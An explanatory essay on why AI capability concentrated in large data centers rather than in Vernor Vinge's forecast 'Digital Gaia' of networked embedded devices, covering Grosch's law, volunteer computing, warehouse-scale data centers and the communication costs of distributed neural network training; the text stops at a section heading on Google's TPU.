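# Why AI capability concentrated in large data centers instead of spreading across small networked devices

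## The forecast of intelligence from many small connected processors

The most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems of the 2020s came out of large data centers, the biggest of which belong to a handful of companies. In the 1990s and 2000s, some forecasters thought superhuman intelligence might instead arise from the small processors in cars, appliances, phones and sensors, once enough of them shared a network. Vernor Vinge (1944–2024), who taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, named this idea Digital Gaia and returned to it several times between 1993 and 2010. AI developed differently mostly because of the costs of hardware, moving data between machines, collecting data, and training.

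### Basic terms

A data center is a building of servers that its operator runs as one facility. A hyperscale data center holds tens of thousands of servers or more. Engineers use "the edge" to mean computers at or near the user or the physical world. These include phones, laptops, sensors and embedded processors, which are small chips inside other objects that control them, such as the chip that controls a car's brakes. A phone is part of the edge even when its app gets every answer from a data center, so an AI system used on a phone may do none of its computing on the phone.

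Most current AI systems are models, which consist of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. Training sets the parameters. Machines run examples through the model, measure the error, adjust each parameter slightly to reduce it, and repeat this many times. Inference is the use of the finished model to produce answers. Training requires more communication between machines than inference does. A thousand machines that each hold a copy of the model can serve a thousand users without exchanging any messages, but machines training one model together must regularly exchange updates because they are all changing the same parameters.

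A FLOP, the unit of computing work, is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is the number performed per second. A machine that sustains 10^15 FLOP/s (one petaflop per second) performs about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP in a day. Bandwidth is the amount of data that a link or a memory can move per second. A model with one billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 gigabytes. A home connection of 100 megabits per second transfers that in 160 seconds. A link of 100 gigabytes per second, roughly as fast as the links between chips in one server, transfers it 8,000 times faster, in a fiftieth of a second.

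Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, and disputes about it are usually over its speed. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge (2005) said a hard takeoff would take perhaps less than 100 hours, with no obvious precursors. He said a soft takeoff would take years, and people might not agree on when it began or ended.

"Centralization" can mean that computing is concentrated in location (few sites), in ownership (few owners) or in control (few decision-makers), and one can occur without the others. Phones are spread over the whole world and belong to billions of people, but control over them is fairly concentrated, because one company can change the software on a large share of them with a single update. A company that trains one model across several of its own data centers disperses the location a little but not the ownership. A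 building that rents floor space to many firms, each with its own servers, concentrates only the location.

### What Vinge wrote, 1993 to 2010

The earliest relevant text is *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), an essay for a symposium that NASA sponsored in March 1993, when microprocessors were already cheap enough to go into ordinary appliances. Vinge expected technology to create greater-than-human intelligence, an event he called the Singularity, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He listed four ways it might happen: computers that are "awake", large computer networks together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human mind. The first three depended largely on better hardware, and he based his dates on the steady progress of hardware over the preceding decades.

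Vinge mentioned embedded processors a few pages later, when he described how the event would look. If networking had spread into "ubiquitous embedded systems", he wrote, "it may seem as if our artifacts as a whole had suddenly wakened." Mark Weiser, of Xerox's research center in Palo Alto, had coined the term "ubiquitous computing" in 1988 for a future in which invisible computers inside everyday objects replace PCs.

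The 1993 sentence is a weaker claim in context than on its own. Just before it, Vinge imagines researchers whose earlier models had all been inert and who were only adjusting some parameters when the breakthrough came. The cause in that passage is therefore an experiment. Everyone else notices the result through the network of embedded processors, and Vinge hedges even that with "it may seem as if". His 1993 list also had no route through embedded processors alone, since the network on it included the people who use it. He wrote that the Internet, as a joint tool of humans and machines, was progressing fastest of the projects he had in mind and might bring on the Singularity before anything else did.

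By 2005, the forecast no longer included people. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, an address to a conference of computing professionals, Vinge (2005) asked what would follow if "fine-grained distributed systems" were "aggressively successful". He answered in two short notes that embedded microprocessors would communicate and the physical world would awake. In such a world, each object would store a record of what and where it is, and would exchange messages with its neighbors, and so in principle with objects anywhere.

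The forecast got its fullest wording, and the name Digital Gaia, in Vinge (2008), *Signs of the singularity*, an essay for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. Vinge set out five scenarios, and this time he separated two kinds of network. The magazine's special report, IEEE Spectrum's *The Singularity* (2008), describes the Internet Scenario as one in which humanity with its networks, computers and databases becomes effective enough to count as a superhuman being. In Digital Gaia, the "network of embedded microprocessors" becomes that effective without people. Vinge thought people could argue indefinitely over whether the Internet Scenario had already happened. He thought Digital Gaia would be harder to deny because the everyday world would become so strange, and that the resulting intelligence would be nothing like a human one.

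Two years later Vinge was, if anything, more confident. In the notes for his conference talk *Species of Mind*, Vinge (2010) listed "Digital Gaia: Fine-grained distributed systems" as one of four paths, beside AI, and called it "a clearcut, credible path to the Singularity". He described it as the extreme ubiquity of networked sensors, logic and effectors (devices that act on their surroundings), some standing alone and others embedded in people and all their artifacts. He also mentioned Karl Schroeder's novel *Ventus* for its conflict between "big iron", slang for large central computers, and ubiquity. Vinge evidently saw that computing might gather in large machines or spread into small ones, but he did not predict which in the notes.

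Another set of notes from that year, Vinge's *Technology and New Populisms* (2010), is more concrete about the engineering. Vinge traced a progression from embedded systems in the 1980s to networked embedded systems and then to fine-grained distribution, where most physical objects can in principle network with any other. He expected two hardware problems to remain at that stage, the disposal of dead communication nodes and power for "high duty-cycle nodes", meaning devices that work most of the time instead of waking briefly to take a reading. A thermostat that wakes once a minute can run on a small battery, but training a model is continuous heavy work, so the power problem was a serious limit. In one of his examples, small devices and data centers work together, with a consumer cooperative collecting its members' demand over peer-to-peer links (direct connections between users' machines)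 and passing it on to the cloud.

Vinge treated Digital Gaia as one of several scenarios and did not attach a probability to it. He opened his April 2005 talk by advising against buying "a single grand projection" and in favor of working out a variety of credible scenarios, and in 2008 he expected the Singularity to come through some combination of his five. AI in computers comes first on his lists of paths from 1993 through 2010. The rise of models trained in data centers therefore counts against Digital Gaia and somewhat in favor of AI in computers, and the window he gave in 1993 does not end until 2030.

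In April 2005 Vinge used the distributed scenario to illustrate a soft takeoff, with time to plan and to build good relations with the new entities, although "suddenly wakened" sounds like a hard one. According to the extract in Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge’s Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum*, he thought a hard takeoff would probably come from intentional research, perhaps by a group working through variations of its own theory until one experiment succeeds and transforms the world in hours.

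In 1993, however, Vinge thought the software would be difficult to devise, with many false starts, so self-aware machines would probably arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. In that case, a great deal of hardware would already exist when the software first worked, and who could use it would depend on whether the hardware was in homes and cars or in a few data centers.

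### Four assumptions behind the scenario

Vinge described an outcome but said almost nothing about how it would happen. Digital Gaia in its strong form would be an intelligence that belongs to the network of small devices and to nobody in particular. The four assumptions below are a reconstruction of what that would require. He did not list them, and he might not have accepted all of them.

1. Most of the world's processing capacity sits in many small devices.
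2. People or software can pool that capacity on one task.
3. Pooling it yields general capability without a central training effort.
4. No single owner can direct the result or stop it.

The assumption about capacity is easy to confuse with a claim about the number of chips. In *Embrace the Swarm*, from the late 1990s, Kevin Kelly counted 200 million computers in the world and 6 billion other chips, or thirty small chips per computer. He also called the small chips dumb and said that a chip in a car's brakes doesn't need to do floating-point math, which is the arithmetic that FLOP measures. At thirty to one, the small chips hold half of all capacity only if each does at least a thirtieth of what a computer does. If a computer were instead a thousand times faster than a brake chip (a ratio invented for illustration), the 6 billion chips would hold about 3 percent of the total.

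Strictly, Digital Gaia needed only enough of the capacity, not most of it. But if data centers hold more capacity than the edge and have faster internal links, a developer there would presumably reach the same capability sooner, so the claim worth testing is that the edge would hold most of the capacity. Vinge's 2010 notes contain no estimate for the embedded network. When he compared computers with the brain, under the heading of AI, he pointed to petaflop machines, which were supercomputers in 2010.

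Scattered devices also can't always combine their capacity. They can do work well if it divides into pieces that never need to communicate. In other work, each piece has to wait for results from the rest, so the slowest link limits the speed of the whole computation, and the 8,000-fold difference between a home connection and a link inside a server matters in full. Vinge described objects that talk to nearby peers and "in principle" across the world, but this doesn't establish that their connections are fast enough. He did regard bandwidth as central, and in 1993 he expected extremely high-bandwidth networking after the Singularity, but that prediction was about the world the new intelligence would live in, not the processors it would come from. Whether pooling works therefore depends on which kind of work produces intelligence, and nobody knew that in 1993 or in 2010.

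The third assumption is the most important and has the least support in the texts. A billion chips that each control a brake or a thermostat exert a great deal of control, but that does not mean that together they can translate a letter or prove a theorem. In 2008 Vinge said that the network "becomes sufficiently effective", but he did not explain what would give it general ability. In the April 2005 talk, he had predicted a rise of problem-solving methods modeled on biology, including neural networks, and described future programming as partly an exercise in training and teaching. He did not say in the talk who would train the embedded network, or on what data.

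In an intermediate case, a company could train a model in one place and then copy it to a billion devices, each running it independently. Inference would be as dispersed as Vinge imagined, and somebody living among these devices might well feel that the world had woken up. The third assumption would still be false, since the model's ability would come from central training, and whoever ran that training could decide what the next copy is like.

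Vinge said little directly about control. The fourth assumption comes from his picture of processors that belong to everyone who owns a car or a refrigerator. It does not follow from dispersed location or even ownership, as the example of phone updates shows. A network that no one controls can also have a common weak point. In April 2005 Vinge devoted a separate scenario to the collapse of computing. The danger he singled out was that semiconductors are everywhere and certain parts are all alike, so one failure could disable a very large number of devices at once.

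## Where computing was cheapest, 1950s to 2011

Before microprocessors, people in the computer industry commonly argued that a large machine gave more calculation per dollar than a small one. While this economy of scale lasted, buyers had no financial reason to spread computing over many small machines, and a forecast like Digital Gaia would have looked odd. The advantage had disappeared by the time Vinge wrote his 1993 essay.

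### Grosch's law and its tests

The best-known version of the argument came from Herb Grosch, an early specialist in scientific computing. In a 1953 paper, quoted in The Shape of Code's *Early research on economies of scale for computer systems* (2025), he wrote that savings grow only with the square root of speed. A machine must therefore be 100 times as fast to make each calculation ten times cheaper. He put a multiplication on a desk calculator at about four cents, while a big machine did a million in an hour for $400, or 0.04 cents each. The big machine was 100 times cheaper per multiplication, so by his rule it should have been 10,000 times as fast. That implies a person with a desk calculator did 100 multiplications an hour, or one every 36 seconds, which is plausible.

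Let S be a machine's speed and C its cost. Grosch held that the cost of one calculation, C/S, is proportional to 1/√S. C is then proportional to √S, so computing power grows as the square of cost. By this rule, a $4 million machine has 4² = 16 times the power of a $1 million machine. Four $1 million machines together have only 4 times the power of one, so the large machine gives four times as much computing for the same money.

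Tests of Grosch's law usually used the more general form C ∝ S^a, in which Grosch's law is the case a = 1/2. Large machines are cheaper per calculation if a is below 1, and small machines are cheaper if a is above 1. If a is exactly 1, size makes no difference, which economists call constant returns to scale.

Grosch based his law on very little data. In Computerwoche's *Grosch's Law Revisited*, he recalled plotting his points on scrap paper in 1949 or 1950. They covered log tables, desk calculators, punched-card equipment and a few one-off electronic computers, whose costs he could only guess. He wrote that the line then fitted well for decades, partly because manufacturers used it to set prices, which made it "a self-fulfilling prophecy". A good fit to price data therefore doesn't prove that large machines cost less to build per unit of power, though buyers had to pay those prices either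 way.

Kenneth Knight's analysis of computers from 1944 to 1967 produced an exponent close to Grosch's. But Knight fitted one model to all the years together, and according to The Shape of Code, fitting each year separately does not give results close to Grosch's law. His data seem to support economies of scale more strongly than they support an exponent of exactly two.

By the 1980s, minicomputers and microcomputers were also on the market. Ein-Dor (1985), in *Grosch's law re-revisited*, grouped computers by size and power and found that the law seemed to hold within each group but not between groups. A buyer could still expect more computing power per dollar from the larger of two similar machines, but not from moving up a class, say from a minicomputer to a mainframe (the large central computer of a company or university). *Comments on “Grosch’s law re-revisited”* (1986) reported a different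 slope for each class and concluded that the law no longer applied to minicomputers. Accounting for whether a machine was IBM or IBM-compatible also improved the analysis, so prices evidently reflected more than computing power.

Mendelson (1987), in *Economies of scale in computing*, went further and found constant returns, meaning no economies of scale. An economist objected in a letter to *ACM forum* (1988) that Mendelson had begun by postulating a "true model" with constant returns, so his finding repeated his assumption. If the objection is right, Mendelson's result is not evidence for constant returns, but the objection does not show that economies of scale existed. According to The Shape of Code, the public data from the years after Knight's study are too sparse to settle the matter, and critics traced some of the published results to regression technique and noise.

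The dispute was narrower than it looks, though, because Ein-Dor and Mendelson both denied that the square law held from one class of machine to the next. With constant returns, four $1 million machines do as much as one $4 million machine, and their owner can put them wherever they are most useful. Mendelson himself said that his result mattered for decisions about whether to centralize computing.

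### What microprocessors changed

The argument lapsed in the early 1990s because microprocessors drove mainframes and minicomputers out of most of the market. In *Future Computing Environments*, written in December 1993, the computer engineer Gordon Bell explained that manufacturers made only a few thousand mainframe processors a year, but hundreds of thousands to tens of millions of a given microprocessor. By the industry's rule of thumb, unit cost falls 10 to 20 percent each time the number produced doubles. Ten times the volume is about 3.3 doublings, which cuts cost by 30 to 52 percent. Bell put the cost advantage of microprocessor-based servers at about half.

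Software had the same advantage to a greater degree. Bell gave the example of a package that costs $10 million a year to develop and maintain, at a company that spends a fifth of its revenue on development. The company has to charge $50,000 a copy if it has 1,000 customers a year, but it can charge $500 if it has 100,000.

Economies of scale still existed, but they now came from making many identical machines instead of larger ones, so even someone who bought a single PC benefited. Bell judged that several systems priced under $1 million could run many of the same applications as a $10 million mainframe, and that the most cost-effective system would ultimately be a cluster of ordinary PCs.

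Those prices made it reasonable in 1993 to expect computing to disperse. The cheapest processors were going into small machines, and engineers expected to link those machines. Bell thought it should become possible within a decade to set up independent, scattered computers as a single system if someone developed a fast network with very short delays. He also expected banks of centrally managed servers to remain, and he warned that networking could use up much of the saving on hardware. A large organization might already spend over $1,000 a year per machine on its local network.

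About a quarter of a century after proposing his law, Grosch made a similar complaint about small machines. He said a cheap minicomputer calculated very fast but ran out of numbers to work on in less than a second unless its owner added disks, memory, printers and software, which made it no longer cheap. The law he was defending had stopped describing the market, but he was right that the price of a processor is only part of the price of useful work. By 2003, hardware made up less than half the total cost of running a computer system, according to *Distributed Computing Economics* (Gray, 2003).

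Cheap microprocessors also changed how large computers were built. Bell (2008), in *Bell's Law For the Birth and Death of Computer Classes*, wrote that machines with several microprocessors displaced minicomputers around 1990 and mainframes around 1995. From the mid-1990s, clusters of these machines replaced custom-built supercomputers. Customers with a few thousand dollars could now buy the same components as those with several hundred million, and only their budgets limited the size of their clusters. Bell expected a single cluster to hold more than a million processors by 2010.

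He expected the small end to grow too. His sales estimates for 2010 ran from tens of computers at around $100 million each to billions of phone-sized devices at under $100. On those figures, buyers would spend a few billion dollars on the largest machines and probably tens of billions or more on the handheld ones. That comparison leaves out ordinary servers, but someone looking at it might understandably have expected most of the world's processing capacity to end up in small devices. Since everyone used much the same kinds of chip, where computing would happen no longer depended on processor prices alone, but also on what else a group of processors needed to do useful work together.

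### Volunteer computing

One way to combine cheap machines was to leave them where they were and ask their owners for idle time. SETI@home, a project that searched radio-telescope recordings for signs of extraterrestrial intelligence, gave volunteers a screen saver that analyzed pieces of the recordings when their computers were not in use. Jim Gray, a database researcher at Microsoft, reported that the project averaged 54 teraflops (5.4 × 10^13 FLOP/s) on 26 January 2003. That was more than the combined peak performance of the four fastest supercomputers on the Top 500, the standard ranking. On 3 February, volunteers contributed about 1,300 years of computing time, equivalent to roughly 475,000 processors running all day. The number of computers taking part was presumably higher, since many were in use or switched off for part of the day.

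The project got all this for very little money. Gray estimated that volunteers had donated more than $1 billion worth of processor time and about $100 million worth of electricity, while the network traffic cost about $1 million. Each job was half a megabyte of data that took a computer 12 hours to process. Gray put the ratio of computing cost to network cost at 10,000 to 1. His own prices give a ratio closer to 3,000 to 1, but he claimed accuracy only to within about a factor of three.

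Gray turned this into a general test. In 2003, one dollar bought about 10 trillion processor instructions or the transfer of one gigabyte across the Internet. Sending work to a distant machine therefore broke even at about 10,000 instructions per byte sent, or roughly a minute of computing per megabyte. He thought it became economical in practice only at around 100,000 instructions per byte. Most everyday work required far less computing per byte. Delivering a web page, for example, cost about ten millionths of a dollar, and 88 percent of that was for the network, so there was little computing to send elsewhere.

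A task can require a lot of computation per byte of input and output and still be unsuitable for volunteers' machines. Gray described a simulation at Cornell of a crack spreading through a mechanical part. It took in 100 megabytes, produced 10 gigabytes and used more than seven years of processor time, or over a million instructions per byte, a ratio that made it look like an excellent candidate. But the force at one point of a solid depends on the forces at neighboring points, so processors working on different regions have to exchange a lot of data while the simulation runs. Gray concluded that the job needed a tightly connected cluster.

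Two problems make it hard to spread a computation across volunteers' computers when the machines must exchange results after every step. The first is delay. Suppose the computation has a million steps. A delay of a tenth of a second per exchange adds 28 hours of waiting, however fast the processors are, while a delay of a ten-thousandth of a second, which is realistic inside a building, adds 100 seconds. The second is that volunteers switch their computers off. If 10,000 machines take part and each has a 99.99 percent chance of answering on time at any given step, all of them answer on time in only 37 percent of steps, so most steps are delayed. SETI@home avoided the second problem because it could send a missing piece to another volunteer while everybody else carried on.

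Volunteer computing set its record much later, in 2020, when Folding@home peaked at 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s, about 45,000 times SETI@home's rate in January 2003. Folding@home simulates how proteins move, for research relevant to new drugs. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calls it the largest collaborative computing project to date and says its peak exceeded the Top 500 supercomputers combined.

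These projects are good evidence that people could pool a great deal of scattered capacity, as Digital Gaia required, and at times they had more raw speed than any single institution. They aren't evidence that volunteers' machines could handle work whose pieces depend on one another, and the machines' total FLOP/s is a poor guide to how fast they could have run the Cornell simulation. The machines were also mostly PCs, not the much weaker embedded processors that Vinge had in mind. Control wasn't dispersed either, since the organizers decided what every volunteer's computer would calculate.

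### Warehouse data centers

The alternative was to buy the same sort of cheap machine in bulk and put them all in one building. *Web Search for a Planet* (Barroso, Dean and Hölzle, 2003) describes how Google did this with clusters of more than 15,000 commodity PCs. Cheap PCs break down often, and in a cluster of that size some are always broken. Google wrote software that tolerated the failures instead of paying for more reliable hardware. According to the paper, the resulting system performed better than one built from fewer, more expensive servers and cost a fraction as much.

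Web search divides fairly well among processors. Different queries can run on different processors, and Google split its index so that several could work on a single query. But search was poorly suited to volunteers' computers, because each query involves little computing and a lot of stored data, and the user wants an answer at once. Gray advised putting the computation near the data. Rendering animation frames took 200,000 to 600,000 instructions per byte, which easily passed his test, yet even film studios routinely did it on local clusters.

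By the end of the 2000s, the designers of large data centers no longer saw them as places to store servers. In *The Datacenter as a Computer*, Barroso and Hölzle (2009) argued that engineers had to design the whole facility as one computer, because large parts of its hardware and software must work together to deliver an Internet service. A company that did this could save money in several ways.

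The internal network was probably the data center's biggest advantage over scattered machines. Gray estimated that networking inside a cluster cost 10,000 times less than networking across the Internet, and his prices roughly support this. A local network connection cost about $200 and carried 50 megabytes per second, or $4 for each megabyte per second. An Internet link of one megabit per second cost $100 a month, which over three years comes to about $29,000 for each megabyte per second, some 7,000 times as much. Gray added that his analysis would fail if telecommunications prices began to fall faster than computing prices, but over the previous forty years they had fallen much more slowly than those of any other information technology.

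Savings on staff were also large. In 2002, Google had 25 operations staff for 10,000 servers and two petabytes (2,000 terabytes) of data. Other companies told Gray that they needed one administrator for every 100 servers and another for every terabyte of storage. At those rates, Google would have needed 100 people for its servers and 2,000 for its data. Most of the difference came from storage, but even for servers alone, Google needed only a quarter of the staff. Its servers were spread over several sites, so the saving came from having one owner run every machine the same way, not from keeping them in one building. Volunteer projects saved even more on maintaining computers, because volunteers looked after their own for free.

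A data center also spends electricity on cooling and on losses in its power equipment. Engineers express this overhead as the ratio of the facility's total power to the power that reaches the computers. With 10 megawatts of servers, a facility with a ratio of 2 draws 20 megawatts, and one with a ratio of 1.2 draws 12 (both ratios are illustrative). At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the price implied by Gray's estimate for SETI@home, the difference costs about $7 million a year. A large operator can afford to design a better cooling system because it spreads the design cost over many servers. This gives it an advantage over a company with a small server room, but not over phones and most home computers, which need no cooling plant.

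Pooling the demand of many users lets an operator keep its servers busier. Gray observed that most computers were idle most of the time, which is why SETI@home had spare computing time to use. Suppose a customer needs 10 servers on average, with a standard deviation of 5. If the customer buys enough to cover three standard deviations above the average, it has 25 servers and uses 40 percent of them on average. If 100 such customers share a data center and their demands vary independently, the average need is 1,000 servers, but the standard deviation is only 5 × √100 = 50. With the same safety margin, the operator needs 1,150 servers instead of 2,500 and keeps 87 percent of them in use on average. The gain depends on the customers being busy at different times, because the operator would still need 2,500 servers if they all peaked on the same evening.

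Finally, a large buyer pays less per machine. The Shape of Code attributes the economies of scale in today's large computer systems to bulk discounts and to fixed costs spread over many systems. At Gray's price of $2,000 for a basic PC, 10,000 machines cost $20 million, so each percentage point of discount saves $200,000. Fixed costs can matter more. If an operator spends $10 million on software to manage its servers, that comes to $1,000 per server for 10,000 servers, but $100,000 per server for 100. Manufacturing volume had made processors cheap for everybody, but only a large owner could spread its own engineering costs over thousands of machines.

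In 2003 it was not obvious that these savings would draw most computing into large facilities. Gray wrote that most applications did not benefit from them. Loudcloud and Exodus had sold outsourced computing to other companies, but it cost them about as much as it would have cost their customers to do the work in-house. Exodus went bankrupt and Loudcloud disappeared. Gray thought outsourcing was economical only when many companies needed almost exactly the same service, as with payroll and email.

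These savings lowered the cost of search and email before AI, and they would apply to any work that an operator can run on thousands of similar machines. The value of each depends on the work. Pooling demand is valuable for a web service whose traffic rises and falls through the day, but it adds little for a job that keeps every machine busy for weeks. A cheap internal network hardly matters for a calculation like SETI@home's but is indispensable for the Cornell simulation. Training one model on many machines resembles the simulation because the machines regularly exchange updates. Bulk discounts, shared staff and pooled demand benefit a large owner even if its servers are in several places, but the cheap network Gray described worked only over short distances, so it was the main reason for putting the machines for a single demanding job in the same building.

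## Why neural network training moved to closely connected chips, 2012 to 2017

In 2012, Google researchers reported training a large neural network on clusters of cheap servers that the company had built for web search. A neural network is a model made of layers of units that pass numbers to one another along connections, and the strength of each connection is one of the model's parameters. A year later, a group from Stanford and the chip maker NVIDIA trained networks at least as large on far fewer machines. Their servers contained graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first designed to draw images, which perform many arithmetic operations at once. The group also linked the servers with a network much faster than ordinary Ethernet, because each step of training required it.

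### One training step

After measuring the error on a batch of examples, the machine works backward through the layers to calculate, for every parameter, how the error would change if that parameter rose slightly. These numbers form the gradient, which the machine uses to adjust the parameters. The gradient has one number per parameter, so it is about as large as the model.

The simplest way to use several machines is to give each one a full copy of the model and a different share of the batch. The machines then calculate different gradients because they process different examples. Suppose a parameter is 0.50 on two machines, one calculates a gradient of +0.2 and the other −0.4, and each update subtracts a tenth of the gradient. If each machine uses its own gradient, the copies move to 0.48 and 0.54. After many such steps, the copies would be two different models, each trained on half the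 data. If the machines first average their gradients to get −0.1, both copies move to 0.51 and remain the same model.

*The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes training a network with about 128 million parameters, the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Eight GPUs each process 65,536 tokens (words or parts of words) per step, which takes about 0.6 seconds at the speed measured on one GPU. Each GPU then has 256 megabytes of gradients, and the GPUs must combine these before any of them can start the next step.

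A model that doesn't fit in one machine's memory has to be split across several, with each machine holding some of the parameters. The machines then exchange intermediate results during each training step as well as at the end.

### From 1,000 machines to 3

In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) trained a network of about one billion parameters for three days on 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 processor cores. They used 10 million unlabeled images from YouTube videos. The best single unit in the trained network could tell faces from other images with 81.7 percent accuracy, compared with 64.8 percent for answering "not a face" every time.

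The Google system was designed to tolerate slow machines. It ran five copies of the network, each spread over 169 machines, and the copies did not wait for one another. Each copy sent its gradients to central servers that held the current parameters, and fetched updated parameters from them. The disadvantage was that a copy often calculated its gradient from parameters that another copy had since changed. *Large Scale Distributed Deep Networks* (Dean, Corrado and colleagues, 2012) describes the software behind the system and reports that training this way worked very well in practice, although there was little theory to explain why.

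Coates, Huval and colleagues reported in *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (2013) that they could train a billion-parameter network on three servers in a couple of days, and an 11.2-billion-parameter network on 16 servers in about three days. Each server had four GPUs of a type sold for home computers, and each GPU performed about 10^12 FLOP/s (1 teraflops) with well-written code. The 64 GPUs in 16 servers could together perform about 64 teraflops, slightly more than SETI@home's volunteers had averaged in January 2003. The servers communicated at up to 56 gigabits per second (Gb/s) over InfiniBand, a type of network common in supercomputers.

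The Stanford setup was also much cheaper. The Register (2013), citing Wired, put Google's equipment at around $1 million and the Stanford system at around $20,000. The $20,000 figure more likely refers to the three-server version than to all 16 servers, since it would leave only $1,250 for each of the 16 servers and its four GPUs.

It is unclear how much of the drop from 1,000 machines to 3 came from the new processors, though, because the Stanford group changed the network at the same time. Google trained all the layers together, while Coates and colleagues trained them one after another. The Stanford network also used the same parameters to encode an image and to reconstruct it, which saved a lot of memory compared with Google's separate sets. And the Stanford group divided a single copy of the network among all its GPUs instead of running several copies.

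More parameters didn't produce better results either. The Stanford network closest to Google's design had about 1.8 billion parameters, and its best unit recognized faces with 88.2 percent accuracy. The best unit in the 11.2-billion-parameter network was 86.5 percent accurate on faces, and the larger network also did worse on cats and human bodies. The experiment is good evidence that a small group could now train very large networks, but not that those networks were more capable than smaller ones.

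A calculation in the same paper shows more clearly why the fast network mattered. A GPU could hold perhaps 250 million parameters, or 1 gigabyte, and compute the gradient for an image in milliseconds. Copying that gigabyte to another machine over ordinary Ethernet took at least 8 seconds. With the batches of 96 images used in the experiments, the GPUs would have computed for perhaps half a second and then sat idle for at least 8 seconds.

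In 2012 it wasn't obvious that GPUs would become the main hardware for training neural networks. Dean and colleagues trained a speech model to a given accuracy on ordinary servers in less than a tenth of the time that a GPU needed, but they were comparing a large cluster with a single GPU. They also pointed out that GPUs were of limited use for models that didn't fit in their memory, which was typically under 6 gigabytes. Coates and colleagues later linked many GPUs closely enough to share one model, which let developers train large models on fast chips.

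Faster links did not remove the problem of communication between machines. *Large-Scale Deep Learning on the YFCC100M Dataset* (2015) describes a 15-billion-parameter network on supercomputers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, where memory and communication were still serious concerns.

### The cost of one exchange

How long an exchange takes depends partly on how the machines organize it. Suppose n machines each hold a gradient of size M and all need the sum. If every machine sends its whole gradient to every other, each sends (n − 1)M, which is 15M for 16 machines. A method called ring all-reduce needs much less:

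1. The machines form a circle, and each cuts its gradient into n equal pieces of size M/n.
2. In each of n − 1 rounds, every machine sends one piece to the next machine, which adds it to its own version of that piece. At the end, each machine holds one piece of the complete sum.
3. In another n − 1 rounds, the machines pass the completed pieces around the circle until everyone has all of them.

Each machine has sent 2(n − 1) pieces of size M/n, so the total is 2M(n − 1)/n. That is 1.5M for four machines and 1.875M for 16, and it never reaches 2M however many machines join. Dividing by the bandwidth B gives the time, as in *Performance Analysis and Comparison of Distributed Machine Learning Systems* (2019):

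T = 2(n − 1)/n × M/B

According to *Communication optimization strategies for distributed deep neural network training* (2020), Patarasuk and a colleague had proved by 2009 that no all-reduce method uses bandwidth better than the ring, and the Chinese company Baidu was apparently the first to apply it to neural networks. The ring later became the basis of *Horovod* (2018), a widely used software library for training on many machines.

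The gradient for a billion parameters at 32 bits each is 4 gigabytes, so when there are many machines, each sends about 8 gigabytes, or 64 gigabits, per step. The table assumes that each step also takes 10 seconds of computing (an invented figure) and that the machines do not compute while they communicate.

| Link speed | Time for one exchange | Share of time spent computing |
|---|---|---|
| 56 Gb/s (InfiniBand, 2013) | 1.1 seconds | 90 percent |
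| 1 Gb/s (ordinary Ethernet) | 64 seconds | 14 percent |
| 60 Mb/s (a home connection) | 18 minutes | 1 percent |

Engineers can halve the exchange time by storing each number in 16 bits, and machines can send the gradient for some layers while still computing others. Synchronizing less often saves more time. But a factor of two makes little difference to a home computer that computes for 10 seconds and then communicates for 18 minutes. The home connection must also upload at 60 megabits per second, since every machine in the ring sends as much as it receives.

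The formula leaves out delay, which grows with the number of machines. *Communication-Efficient Distributed Deep Learning* (2020) gives the total delay as 2(n − 1) times the delay of a single message. Sixteen servers need 30 rounds of messages, which take negligible time at a few microseconds each. With 10,000 home computers and a delay of 0.05 seconds per message, the rounds add 17 minutes to every step, even if the messages are empty. Passing results up and down a tree of machines would take only about 27 rounds, but Avesani and colleagues note that the machines near the top can then become a bottleneck when the gradient is large.

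### Why many small machines do worse

The amount of data each machine sends hardly depends on how fast the machine is. A weak processor with a full copy of the model must send the same 8 gigabytes as a GPU, after doing much less computation.

If 64 GPUs share the same 10-second step, each running at 10^12 FLOP/s, then each does 10^13 FLOP for the 8 gigabytes it exchanges, or 1,250 FLOP per byte. With 6,400 processors that are each a hundredth as fast, the computing still takes 10 seconds, but each processor does only 12.5 FLOP per byte. If every small processor has its own 56 Gb/s link, the exchange takes no longer than before, apart from the added delay, but the system needs 100 times as many fast links for the same amount of computing. If each link is also a hundredth as fast, the exchange takes 114 seconds and the machines compute only 8 percent of the time.

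In 2003, Jim Gray put the break-even point for sending work over the Internet at about 10,000 instructions per byte. Even the 64 GPUs perform far fewer instructions per byte than that, and their calculation is practical only because bandwidth is much cheaper inside a building.

A larger batch lets each machine compute for longer between exchanges. But once a batch is large, averaging over more examples makes the gradient only slightly more accurate, so much of the extra computation is wasted.

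In 2012, Dean and colleagues at Google split single copies of several networks over more and more machines. A speech network with 42 million parameters ran fastest on 8 machines, at 2.2 times the speed of one. Adding more machines slowed it down, because each had little work left to do and communication took up most of the time. An image network with 1.7 billion parameters still gained from 81 machines, partly because it was larger and partly because its units connected only to nearby units, so the machines exchanged fewer messages. Yet even with a network that suited the method, and inside a data center, 81 machines were only about 12 times faster than one. Coates and colleagues found the same pattern with GPUs. Adding more of them sped up small networks only a little and large networks much more.

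Memory is another obstacle for small devices. The parameters alone occupy 4 gigabytes in this example, and training also needs room for the gradient and intermediate results. Splitting the model reduces each device's share, but it can require far more frequent communication. In an example from Avesani and colleagues, eight GPUs divide the calculations within each layer of the small GPT-2-like network and have to combine 50 megabytes of results every 1.5 milliseconds on the forward pass. If the GPUs pass data around a ring, each one sends about 88 megabytes every time they combine results, which would take nearly 12 seconds over a 60-megabit-per-second connection. Engineers therefore usually keep such groups of chips inside one server.

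Google's 2012 system let copies of the model run independently so that it didn't have to wait for its slowest machines, but this did not become the standard method for training the largest models. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google, still describes language-model training as generally requiring all the chips to synchronize at every step, which means one failure can stop the whole run.

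### The origin of Google's TPU

Google designed its first neural network chip to reduce the cost of running inference for a very large number of users, not to address synchronization.
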